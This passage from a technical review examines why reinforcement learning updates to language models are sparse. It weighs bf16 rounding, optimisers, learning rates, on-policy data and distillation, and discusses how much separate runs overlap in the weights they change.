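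An inspector who receives 32-bit checkpoints should therefore not expect to find many identical weights, whichever method the developer used. Rounding both checkpoints to bf16 before comparing them would give a share of identical weights closer to the surveys' figures. Miahi and Belilovsky did this for their run with a master copy.

The rounding rule can also affect how many weights change. Gao and Gao propose stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the closer neighbour more likely. In the earlier example, after one step of 0.000003, the weight would have about a 2.5% chance of moving to 0.02014, rather than none. On average, the rounded value equals the master copy.

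Runs trained with unbiased rounding scored more than one point higher in 18 of 25 matched pairs and lower in only one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. This gives developers a practical reason to adopt it. Bf16 copies exported with unbiased rounding would show more changed weights than copies exported with ordinary rounding, even from the same master copy.

### The effect of the optimiser

Plain SGD changes each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. Adam adds momentum (the running average $m$) and an adaptive step size, which comes from dividing by $\sqrt{v}$. *Do We Need Adam?* separates the effects of the two by also testing RMSProp, which has the adaptive step size but no momentum, and SGD with momentum. Its results for GRPO on maths problems with Qwen3-8B were as follows.

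| Optimiser | Momentum | Adaptive step size | Unchanged at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.30% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 86.47% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 99.99% |
| SGD | No | No | 99.99% |

SGD, which does not adapt its step sizes, gave extremely sparse updates, and adding momentum made no visible difference. The paper's conjecture is that adaptive step sizes enlarge small updates that would otherwise disappear in rounding, and its measurements support this. RL gradients are tiny, and in a coding run AdamW effectively multiplied most of them by between 1 and 10, despite its nominal learning rate of 0.000001. SGD multiplied every gradient by its learning rate of 0.1, so for gradients of the same size, its steps would have been 10 to 100 times smaller than most of AdamW's.

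The smaller steps did not make the SGD model worse. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 70.0% on six maths and science tests, compared with 69.5% for AdamW. The difference in sparsity persisted in a longer run. After 500 steps on automatically generated puzzles, SGD had left 99.8% of the weights in a 1.7-billion-weight model unchanged, while AdamW had left 86.7% unchanged.

The 99.99% figure probably overstates the share of weights that stayed the same, because very small steps mainly change very small weights, and the fixed tolerance hides those changes. An exact comparison might show considerably more changed weights. Still, the optimiser can clearly greatly affect measured sparsity while the reward, the data and the resulting performance stay much the same.

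Other optimisers could change the figure again. Gao and Gao also tested Muon, which makes the steps for different weights nearly equal in size. At a learning rate of 0.000001, almost none of its individual steps were large enough to change a bf16 value.

### Cause or amplifier?

Miahi and Belilovsky agree with Zhu and colleagues that bf16 hides small changes, but the two groups disagree about why so many changes are small enough to hide. Miahi and Belilovsky mainly attribute this to the combination of bf16 with the low learning rates that RL needs to remain stable. Zhu and colleagues think that a pretrained model steers RL towards certain parts of its weight matrices, so the other parts receive only weak updates and rounding makes them look untouched.

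Experiments that make rounding matter less do not settle the dispute, because hidden changes should become visible under either explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They cite this and the 32-bit result of Shenfeld and colleagues as evidence that sparsity is only a surface effect. Miahi and Belilovsky cite the same 32-bit result as evidence that precision is responsible for the sparsity.

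Zhu and colleagues' main argument against precision as the sole explanation is that small steps can accumulate in the master copy of the weights. Verl, a widely used program for RL training, keeps the optimiser's records in 32-bit precision and adds up gradients in the same format, so small steps are not lost individually. A thousand steps of 0.000001 in the same direction would move a weight by 0.001, about sixteen times the movement needed to change the bf16 value of a weight of 0.02. If that weight is still unchanged after a long run, something other than rounding must have kept its total movement small.

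This is a good objection to the idea that rounding erases each step, but it does not show that RL favours particular weights, because steps that cancel out would have the same result. Suppose every weight moved up or down by 0.000001 at random, a thousand times. A typical weight would end up about 0.00003 from where it started. Around a third of the weights near 0.01 would then have a new bf16 value, as would about one in twenty of those near 0.02. Most weights of ordinary size would be unchanged, even though training had treated every weight alike. Real gradients are not random like this, but the example shows that updates can be highly sparse over a whole run without training favouring any particular weights.

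The pattern of the changes is the better evidence for such a preference. In five RL models trained from the same starting point, Zhu and colleagues found that the changes formed stripes, with some rows or columns of a matrix changing in most of the runs. In a separate run, they found that the most heavily changed rows and columns were largely the same at steps 240, 720 and 1,200. Under Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation, small weights should change most often, but this would produce stripes only if the small weights were themselves arranged in stripes. Zhu and colleagues' explanation accounts for the stripes more naturally.

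Weight size still partly explains which weights change. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance, and they attribute this to rounding. Separate runs from one model start with the same small weights, so this effect alone should lead them to change many of the same positions.

Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's matrices, which altered the individual weights but preserved what the model computed. In the rotated layers, the positions that RL changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure determines where changes occur. But the rotation changed which weights were small, so an explanation based on rounding also predicts the loss of overlap.

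The two explanations predict different changes in weights of the same size in a 32-bit master copy. If rounding accounts for the pattern, these weights should have moved by similar amounts wherever they are in a matrix. If RL favours certain regions, the weights there should have moved further, and the stripes should remain visible without rounding.

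## Whether sparsity comes from reinforcement learning, on-policy data or the learning rate

Rounding can hide only small changes, so something else must explain why RL usually makes smaller changes than SFT. One possible cause is RL itself. Learning from a reward, or from a preference for one answer over another, might require less change to the weights than imitation does, or the limits that algorithms such as GRPO place on changes to the model might keep the weight changes small. Another possible cause is on-policy data, since a model that trains on text it was already likely to write may have little to change. A third is the learning rate, which developers usually set much lower for RL than for SFT.

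These features tend to occur together, so comparing ordinary RL and SFT checkpoints cannot separate their effects. Some less common kinds of training can, because the explanations predict different results for them. In the table below, "foreign" answers are ones that people or other models wrote.

| If sparsity comes from | SFT on the model's own answers | Preference training on foreign answers | SFT on foreign answers in small steps |
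|---|---|---|---|
| RL itself | Dense | Sparse | Dense |
| On-policy data | Sparse | Dense | Dense |
| The learning rate | Sparse only at a low rate | Sparse only at a low rate | Sparse |

### SFT on a model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the sparsity comes from training on in-distribution text, whether or not it is strictly on-policy. To test this, they ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers, after discarding the rejected ones. They also measured a model trained with RAFT++, which repeats this sampling and SFT in rounds, and compared both with SFT and DPO on other text.

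| Training | Text | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on accepted answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | In-distribution | 91.2% |
| RAFT++, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | In-distribution | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | In-distribution | 81.4% |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | Foreign | 6.8% |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Foreign | 6.8% |
| DPO, Zephyr-7b-beta | Foreign | 7.7% |

SFT on the model's own answers gave a sparser update than eight of the ten RL and preference models in the main survey, while DPO on answers the model had not written gave an update as dense as that of ordinary SFT. On-policy data would explain both results, whereas the choice between SFT and preference training does not by itself determine whether an update is sparse.

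The evidence that RL itself doesn't cause the sparsity is weaker than it looks, because SFT on accepted answers is similar to RL. Its gradient is the same sum as GRPO's, with an advantage of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, so a correctness check still determines which answers the model learns from. On-policy distillation is a better test because it uses no reward.

Eurus-2 went through SFT from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on supplied solutions and at a learning rate of 0.00002, and at most 15% of its weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues do not give the learning rate for their own SFT run, so a lower rate there could account for some or all of the difference. The foreign-data figures may also contain a copying error, because the SFT and DPO rows for Llama are identical and the paper's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr where its table gives 7.7%.

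### The KL penalty and gradient clipping

The KL penalty and gradient clipping restrain RL updates, but they do not appear to cause most of the sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with both restraints and 68.8% without them. SimPO, which has no KL term, also produced sparse updates.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. It is different from GRPO's clipping of probability ratios. Gradient clipping probably matters little because, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* points out, Adam largely cancels out any uniform change in gradient size.

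The same property of Adam weakens an intuitive argument for on-policy data as the cause of sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that text that is already probable should require little change to the weights. Such text may well produce small gradients, but with Adam, small gradients do not necessarily mean small steps. On-policy text would have to make successive gradients less consistent, or have some other effect, to keep the total movement small.

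### The learning rates behind the 2025 checkpoints

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* lists the learning rates that developers reported for the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey. The table below shows those rates alongside the survey's sparsity figures.

| Trained model | Method | Learning rate | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | SFT | 0.000002 | 6% to 15% |
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT | 0.000005 | 6% to 15% |
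| Eurus-2-7B | SFT | 0.00002 | 6% to 15% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 0.0000005 | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 0.0000005 | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7b | KTO | 0.0000005 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-Base-8B | KTO | 0.0000005 | 81.2% |
| Eurus-2-7B | PRIME | 0.0000005 | 77.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 0.000001 | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 0.000001 | 80.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | SimPO | 0.000001 | 86.5% |
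| Mistral-ORPO-beta | ORPO | 0.000008 | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Not disclosed | 86.0% |

The median learning rate was 0.000005 for SFT and 0.0000005 for RL and preference training, a tenfold difference, so comparing the two groups also compares high and low learning rates. But among the RL and preference models, the learning rate predicts sparsity only loosely. Sparsity ranges from 77.0% to 96.0% in the five models trained at 0.0000005, and from 68.5% to 86.5% in the three trained at 0.000001.

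The learning rate alone does not easily explain the ORPO model's sparsity. Its rate was 1.6 times that of the smaller Tulu SFT model and four times that of the larger one, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same. On-policy data does not easily explain the sparsity either. Training began from the Mistral base model, with no SFT stage to fit the model to the stored answers first, and ORPO's loss includes an ordinary imitation term for the better answer in each pair. On Mukherjee and colleagues' account, this should have produced a dense update, as DPO did with Zephyr.

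The number of training steps may explain the ORPO result. With Adam, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.000008 could move a weight as far as 16,000 steps at 0.0000005, so a short run at a high rate can leave more weights unchanged than a long run at a low rate. The list of rates does not include step counts, so we can't use it to test this explanation. The choice of data may also matter, since a sister model, mistral-orpo-alpha, had only 53.2% of its weights unchanged after training with the same method.

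### Changing only who writes the text

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, researchers at the University of Cambridge tested on-policy data and the learning rate separately. They used distillation, training each student to match a fixed teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The teacher generated the answers in the off-policy runs, and the student generated them in the on-policy runs. The optimiser, the questions and the number of steps stayed the same.

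The researchers also varied how they measured the mismatch between the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ and the teacher's $\pi_T$. At each position, they used one of two forms of KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. Forward KL heavily penalises a student that gives little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. Reverse KL penalises a student that gives much probability to tokens the teacher rates as very unlikely. Developers usually pair forward KL with off-policy text and reverse KL with on-policy text, but the researchers tried all four combinations.

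In the main experiment, the students were Llama models with 1 billion weights and the teachers were Llama models with 8 billion. The researchers trained a separate teacher for each of three tasks: medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then trained all of each student's weights for 150 steps, with 32 questions per step, at a learning rate of either 0.00001 or 0.00005. They repeated each run with three random seeds. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001.

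At the lower learning rate, between 85.3% and 89.6% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 51.9% to 60.0% at the higher rate. Whether the text was on-policy or off-policy made much less difference, and off-policy runs were at least as sparse as on-policy runs in every matched comparison. With on-policy text, reverse KL generally gave somewhat sparser updates than forward KL.

The sparser updates did not come from learning less. With forward KL, students averaged between 71% and 73% on the three tasks at both learning rates and with both kinds of text. The higher rate lowered the average score on seven unrelated tests by 11.2 to 14.0 percentage points, while the lower rate changed it by at most 1.3 points.

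For Countdown, the researchers went beyond two rates and two writers. Sparsity fell in a roughly straight line as they raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00006. They also generated text from mixtures of the two models, using

$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

Here $\lambda=1$ gives the student's own text and $\lambda=-1$ gives the teacher's. Values in between blend the two, and values beyond them (with some safeguards) give extra weight to the tokens that one model favours more than the other. Sparsity changed little across the whole range.

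The two sources of text were very different. At the start of training, the student assigned its own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teacher assigned them only about 20%. If on-policy text strongly favoured sparse updates, a gap this large should have made the effect visible.

The learning rate remained the main influence on sparsity with Qwen2.5 students, with a threshold of 0.00000001, and without gradient clipping. The same was true in a longer test on maths problems, where teacher answers averaged 622 tokens and training lasted up to 1,000 steps. In that test, which had only one run per condition, 92% to 93% of the weights were unchanged at the lower learning rate and 63% to 70% at the higher one.

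In one variant, the teacher wrote the text, and training raised the student's probability of a single token drawn from the teacher's probabilities at each position. The learning rate again governed sparsity. This is nearly the test of SFT with a small learning rate on answers the model didn't write, and the result favours the learning rate over both on-policy data and RL itself as the source of sparsity.

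### What the distillation experiment leaves open

The lower learning rate in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* was twice that of the 8-billion-weight Tulu SFT model, one of the 2025 checkpoints. Yet the distilled students kept more than 85% of their weights unchanged, compared with about 7% for the Tulu model. The distillation runs lasted only 150 steps, which probably explains part of the difference. The result is therefore about the effect of the learning rate at a fixed number of steps, and does not give a rate below which any run will be sparse.

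The number format may also matter. If the students had only bf16 weights, with no 32-bit master copy, rounding alone would produce similar figures. By extrapolation from the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, a typical step would be too small to change about 83% to 92% of weights at a learning rate of 0.00001, and roughly half of them at 0.00005. This is a conjecture, because the number format is not in the paper's list of distillation settings. If it is right, rounding would have discarded most small steps before they could add up, and the experiment could have missed an effect of on-policy data that appears only when small steps accumulate.

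The experiment was also limited to students with at most 1.5 billion weights and answers of at most about 2,000 tokens. More importantly, every run in the comparison used distillation. The researchers varied the source of the text but did not compare training on a reward with training by imitation, so their results cannot rule out a separate effect of the reward.

### On-policy distillation, SFT and RL

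Two papers from June 2026 make that missing comparison, though they control the other settings less closely. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights using SFT. They then trained the resulting checkpoint with on-policy distillation from a 32-billion-weight teacher and, separately, with GRPO using a reward for correct answers. They rounded the checkpoints to bf16 and measured sparsity with the relative test.

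| Training | Reference checkpoint | Learning rate | Steps | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Base model | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 | 5,375 | 8.1% |
| On-policy distillation | SFT model | 0.000001 | 299 | 51.6% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | SFT model | 0.000001 | 1,023 | 77.2% |

The SFT figure is weak evidence about the effect of imitation because that run also had a peak learning rate ten times higher, many more steps, different data and a different starting point. Comparing distillation with RL is more informative because both runs started from the same weights, trained on on-policy text, and used the same maths questions and learning rate. RL changed 22.8% of the weights and distillation changed 48.4%, even though RL took more than three times as many steps. On-policy data, the learning rate and the number of steps therefore cannot explain why RL gave the sparser update.

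The main remaining difference is the training signal. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it raises a harmless word's probability when the word appears in a right answer and lowers it when the word appears in a wrong one. These changes partly cancel. In this form of on-policy distillation, each token has its own advantage, equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. This signal is therefore more likely to change a token's probability in the same direction each time.

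This reasoning fits the earlier evidence that successive RL gradients are often inconsistent with each other, but Shen and colleagues did not test it directly. Their two runs also had different batch sizes, 64 for distillation and 512 for RL. The distillation result was fairly stable, with between 48.6% and 57.1% of the weights staying the same when they used other teachers, other student sizes, and code instead of maths.

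Shen and colleagues also repeated the distillation with answers the teacher had written, and the overall size of the update grew only modestly. They do not report the sparsity of these runs. Still, the result agrees with the finding from the smaller Llama students that who wrote the text matters little, and it extends that finding to a larger model at a typical RL learning rate.

In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured seven models trained with on-policy distillation, including a vision-language model and an agent that acts in a simulated household. Training left between 63.7% and 83.0% of each model's weights unchanged at the 0.00001 tolerance, so a sparse update does not require a reward.

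Their closest comparison with SFT started from the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model and used DeepScaleR as the teacher. On-policy distillation left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on DeepScaleR's answers left 26.6% unchanged. The two students improved by similar amounts on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 29.2% to 39.4% with distillation and to 38.3% with SFT. But the SFT update was about 17 times larger relative to the size of the original weights.

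Yu and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of 0.00001 for three passes through the data, and distillation at 0.000001 for one. The learning rate alone might explain the difference in sparsity, and an SFT run at 0.000001 would have been a much better comparison. Their experiments with vision-language models give more support for an effect of the training signal. With the same starting model and geometry problems, RL left 88.0% of the weights unchanged and on-policy distillation left 66.8%. Shen and colleagues found the same ordering.

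### A dense update from RL

Even RL on a model's own answers can change most of its weights. JustRL is a 1.5-billion-weight maths model trained with a simple GRPO recipe from the same DeepSeek starting point as DeepScaleR. Yu and colleagues found that only 34.7% of JustRL's weights were unchanged, compared with 77.9% of DeepScaleR's. JustRL's figure is close to the 29.0% they found for SFT on answers that JustRL had written.

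Yu and colleagues describe the checkpoint as atypical but do not identify a cause. Long training is one possible cause. The two ProRL models in Zhu and colleagues' survey, which had long RL runs from the same starting point, also changed more than 60% of their weights. JustRL may therefore be less unusual among long RL runs than it seems when compared with DeepScaleR.

Figures from the two papers are not always comparable. Zhu and colleagues reported 53.8% for DeepScaleR on the relative test, while Yu and colleagues first rounded both checkpoints to bf16 and found that 77.4% of the weights were exactly equal. DeepScaleR's developers released it in 32-bit format, so the relative test can detect changes that rounding to bf16 would erase. This probably explains the gap and could affect the ProRL figures in the same way.

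Yu and colleagues used JustRL, whose own RL update was dense, as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The student's update left 69.8% of its weights unchanged, which made it about as sparse as many RL updates.

### Conservative forms of SFT

Developers can also design imitation to make smaller or more selective changes. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, did this for models that control robots. Their method gives less weight to demonstrations that the model currently predicts badly. If an example's ordinary loss is $L$, they multiply its gradient by

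$$e^{-L/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that controls how cautious the training is. With $\tau=1$, an example with a loss of 1 keeps about 37% of its weight, and one with a loss of 3 keeps about 5%. As the model improves on a difficult example, its loss falls and its weight rises. The paper reports that this keeps updates sparse without any RL.

The same researchers compared plain SFT with PPO on a robot model. PPO changed 15% of the weights and SFT changed 30%, a much smaller contrast than in most of the language-model studies. They also ran PPO without clipping the probability ratios. Average success on earlier tasks was 49% before training. It fell to 39% after PPO with clipping, 3% after PPO without clipping and 9% after SFT. Clipping helped this model keep old skills, but these success rates don't show how much clipping affects the number of changed weights.

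For language models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reweight supplied answers in a related way in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. A token counts for less if the model being trained is less likely than the model that wrote the answer to continue it the same way. This makes SFT on another model's text more like training on the model's own text. During later RL, the weights of models trained this way changed less than those of models that began with ordinary SFT. The size of an RL update can therefore depend on the SFT before it as well as on RL itself.

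### Why RL usually runs at low learning rates

The learning rate is a separate setting, but RL limits which values developers can use. Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, which is the median rate for the SFT models in the 2025 survey.

A bad step is harder to recover from in on-policy training than in SFT. In SFT, the next batch contains the same supplied answers whatever the last step did to the model. In RL, the model generates the next batch, so a step that damages the model also damages its training data. With GRPO, the damage can also remove the signal needed for recovery, since a question that the model always gets wrong contributes no learning signal.

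Adam can make this worse. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* suggests that one unusual batch with very large gradients pushes $m$, the running average of gradients, in a bad direction and inflates $v$, the running average of squared gradients. At the settings used in that study, the batch's effect on $m$ mostly fades within a few dozen steps, while much of its effect on $v$ lasts for hundreds. Because Adam divides by $\sqrt{v}$, the steps that should correct the error are then too small. During this period, an off-policy student still trains on good text, but an on-policy student trains on its own poor answers.

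The researchers themselves followed the usual pattern of using a lower learning rate for RL than for SFT. They trained the teachers with LoRA, at a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT and 0.00001 for GRPO. When they later applied RL to the distilled students, again with LoRA, they lowered the rate to 0.000002.

DPO and KTO had some of the lowest learning rates in the 2025 survey. Instability from self-generated data cannot explain this, because the answers in preference training are usually fixed in advance. Low learning rates are therefore common to on-policy RL and off-policy preference training, perhaps for different reasons, and developers can use them for SFT as well.

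## Whether separate runs change the same weights

A low learning rate can explain why RL changes few weights, but not which ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs from the same starting model changed many of the same weights, even when the random seed, the data and the algorithm all differed. They suggest that a pretrained model contains a partly reusable "subnetwork" that RL consistently updates. If so, the location of the changes might be evidence about RL itself, depending on how much unrelated runs would overlap anyway.

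### Measuring overlap

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of weights that two runs changed. One-sided overlap is the share of one run's changes that the other run also made. Jaccard overlap is the number of weights that both runs changed, divided by the number that at least one of them changed:

$$o_A=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad o_B=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|},\qquad J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 weights, run A changes 300 and run B changes 200, including 120 that run A also changes. Then $o_A$ is 120/300, or 40%, $o_B$ is 120/200, or 60%, and $J$ is 120/380, or 0.32.

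If the runs chose their weights independently, B would change the same share of A's weights as of any others. The one-sided overlap expected by chance is therefore the share of all weights that the other run changed, which is 20% for $o_A$ and 30% for $o_B$ in this example. For runs that change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is

$$J_{\text{chance}}=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

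If two runs each change a random share $p$ of the weights, their expected Jaccard overlap is $p/(2-p)$. When each run changes 60% of the weights, this is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, so an overlap of that size can arise by chance.

Jaccard overlap also cannot be high when the runs change very different numbers of weights. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) examines coding, tool-use and memory agents trained with RL from one model. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports that training changed between 3.2% and 54.3% of the weights, depending on the agent. Even if the largest set of changed weights contained all of the smallest, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.06.

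Both measures depend on what counts as a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted only weights that moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in their matrix. In an RL run on a 14-billion-parameter model, no weights met this threshold, so there was no set of changed weights to compare. The paper recommends ranking the weights by how far they moved and taking the top 5%, 10% or 30%.

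### Overlap across seeds, data and algorithms

Mukherjee and colleagues made three comparisons, using one-sided overlap.

| What differed | Run | Weights changed | Also changed by the other run | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Seed 42 | 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Seed | Seed 123 | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | Tulu preference data | 36.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Data | PRIME maths data | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
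| Seed, data and algorithm | DPO | 12.9% | 59.1% | 23.0% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | PRIME | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Every overlap figure is well above chance. But when two runs differed only in their seed, about 40% of the weights changed in each run were unchanged in the other, so the subnetwork varies considerably between runs.

The seed and data comparisons appear to use only DPO. DPO trains on stored answers, so changing the seed mostly reorders the examples, whereas in on-policy RL it would also change the answers the model trains on. Only the last comparison includes an on-policy run, which it compares with a DPO run.

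In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues compared five runs of RL with verifiable rewards. The runs started from the same 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model but used different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. In the seven main matrices of the 13th layer, the average Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

These results are closer to those of Mukherjee and colleagues than they look. When two runs each change 60% of the weights, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. Here and in the seed comparison, the overlap is roughly a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

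*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) ran a more uniform experiment. It trained one SFT model with GRPO in five separate runs, one each on maths, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. Each run lasted 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000002 and changed about 30% of the weights. In the 17th layer, the sets of weights changed by different runs had a pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

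The overlap for all ten pairs of subjects fell within that narrow range. Maths overlapped with agent tasks as much as with coding, so the overlap gives almost no information about what the model learned in each run. It seems to reflect the starting model and perhaps the shared training settings.

### Stripes in the weight matrices

The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found across their five runs follow the layout of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention has several parallel units called heads. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix passes the result on.

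In the query, key and value matrices, the stripes ran along rows, and each row produces one internal channel of a head. In the output matrix, they ran along columns, which each read one such channel. Training therefore changed the weights attached to some channels much more than others, both between heads and within them. Stripes in the other direction, along the columns of the query matrix and the rows of the output matrix, were much weaker.

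The stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in RL versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the 24-billion-weight Mistral-Small.

### Rotating weights without changing the model

In their rotation experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. A rotation $R$ can mix the channels within a head as long as the next matrix reverses it. If $W_V$ is the head's value matrix and $W_O$ is its part of the output matrix, the replacements are

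$$W_V \to R\,W_V,\qquad W_O \to W_O\,R^{-1}$$

The two rotations cancel, so the model's output stays the same. The researchers also shuffled whole heads, which doesn't change the output either. They applied the rotation and the shuffle to layer 20, and only the rotation to layer 25.

Overlap with an ordinary run fell to the chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in all the others.

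Overlap therefore depends on how the starting model stores its computation, not just on what it computes. But rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, a 45-degree rotation that mixes weights of 0.3 and 0.0001 produces two weights of about 0.212 in size. It alters the steps too, because Adam scales each weight's step separately. The shuffle is even less informative. It puts a different head at the same position in the matrix, so overlap should fall under any explanation.

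### How much overlap rounding would produce

Because rounding lets small weights change most easily, two runs from the same model should overlap to some extent even if RL favours no particular region. If $f$ is the probability that a weight of a given size changes, the expected one-sided overlap between otherwise unrelated runs is

$$o=\frac{\text{mean}(f^2)}{\text{mean}(f)}$$

This is higher than the chance level, $\text{mean}(f)$, whenever some weights change more easily than others.

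A rough estimate of the size of this effect assumes that a model's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that training moves each weight by a random amount whose typical size is the same throughout the matrix. That typical size can then be set so that the right share of weights changes after rounding.

| Comparison | Measure | Expected by chance | Measured | Rounding and random movement |
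|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with two seeds | One-sided | 37% | 60.5% | 59% |
| Five RL runs, query matrix | Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| RL on different subjects | Jaccard | 0.18 | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Maths and coding RL, changes above 1% only | Jaccard | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The last row uses the same typical movement as the row above it, so the calculation also predicts what happens under a stricter definition of change. The calculation reproduces nearly all of the measured overlap without assuming that RL favours any part of the model.

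Real training does not move every weight by the same typical amount, and the calculation alone does not explain the stripes. A preference for certain regions could still exist alongside the effect of rounding. But the overlap figures alone are poor evidence for such a preference, because runs without one would produce almost the same figures.

### The missing comparison with SFT

That calculation isn't specific to RL. Two SFT runs with equally small steps should overlap to a similar extent, and so might an SFT run and an RL run from the same model. None of these studies measured the overlap between SFT masks, and no other paper seems to report it.

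Ordinary SFT runs would not be a useful comparison for RL runs. If two SFT runs each change 93% of the weights, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is already 0.87, so the measured overlap can exceed chance by at most 0.13. A fair comparison needs SFT and RL runs that change about the same number of weights.

MiniMath, the unusually sparse SFT model that Wu and colleagues measured, may be suitable. It has the same starting point as DeepScaleR and several other RL models, so someone could compare its mask with theirs. Another option is the ranking method from *What Broke & Why*, which selects the same number of weights from each run. Applying it to 32-bit copies would also remove the advantage that rounding gives to small weights.

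Until someone makes this comparison, high overlap with a known RL run is not evidence that a developer used RL, because it may only show that both runs began from the same model and took small steps.

### Same places, different directions

Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. Suppose one run adds 0.01 to each of two weights, while another adds 0.01 to the first and subtracts 0.01 from the second. The masks are identical, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, but the updates are orthogonal, meaning their cosine similarity is 0.

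In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Kejian Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model separately on maths, science, coding and logic, using both RL and SFT. The cosine similarity between RL updates for different tasks averaged about 0.00001. For SFT updates, its absolute value was between about 0.1 and 1, and some pairs, such as maths and code, pointed in opposite directions. Two random lists of 1.5 billion numbers would typically have a cosine similarity with an absolute value of about 0.00003, so the RL updates were no more alike than random ones.

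The paper attributes this partly to GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero within each group. Any part of the gradient that all the answers in a group share, perhaps because of a common format, therefore cancels out. SFT has no such cancellation, so two tasks whose answers share a style can push the weights in the same direction.

Kejian Zhu and colleagues prove that this cancellation limits the inner product of two tasks' gradients, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. However, short gradients have a small inner product even when they point in the same direction, so the proof does not show that RL updates are orthogonal.

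The measurements also used LoRA, which can make updates from separate runs look less similar. One of LoRA's two small matrices starts with random values and the other at zero. If two runs start with different random values, their first updates will be nearly orthogonal even on identical tasks. For a LoRA of rank 16 on a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the cosine between them would be about 16/4,096, or 0.004. This effect weakens as training changes the random matrix, so it could matter more for small RL updates than for large SFT ones.

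McClendon's results fit this pattern. He used rank-16 LoRA to train Qwen3-8B with RL in separate runs on easier and harder tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. The cosine similarity between the two runs' updates rose from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth. About 65% of the changed weights overlapped, but largely because both runs applied LoRA to the same matrices.

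McClendon argues that the low cosine similarity between updates from separate runs is real, because two checkpoints from one run had a similarity of about 0.8, while random LoRA updates had a similarity below 0.0001. But checkpoints from one run share their random starting values. Two runs on the same tasks with different seeds would have been a better control.

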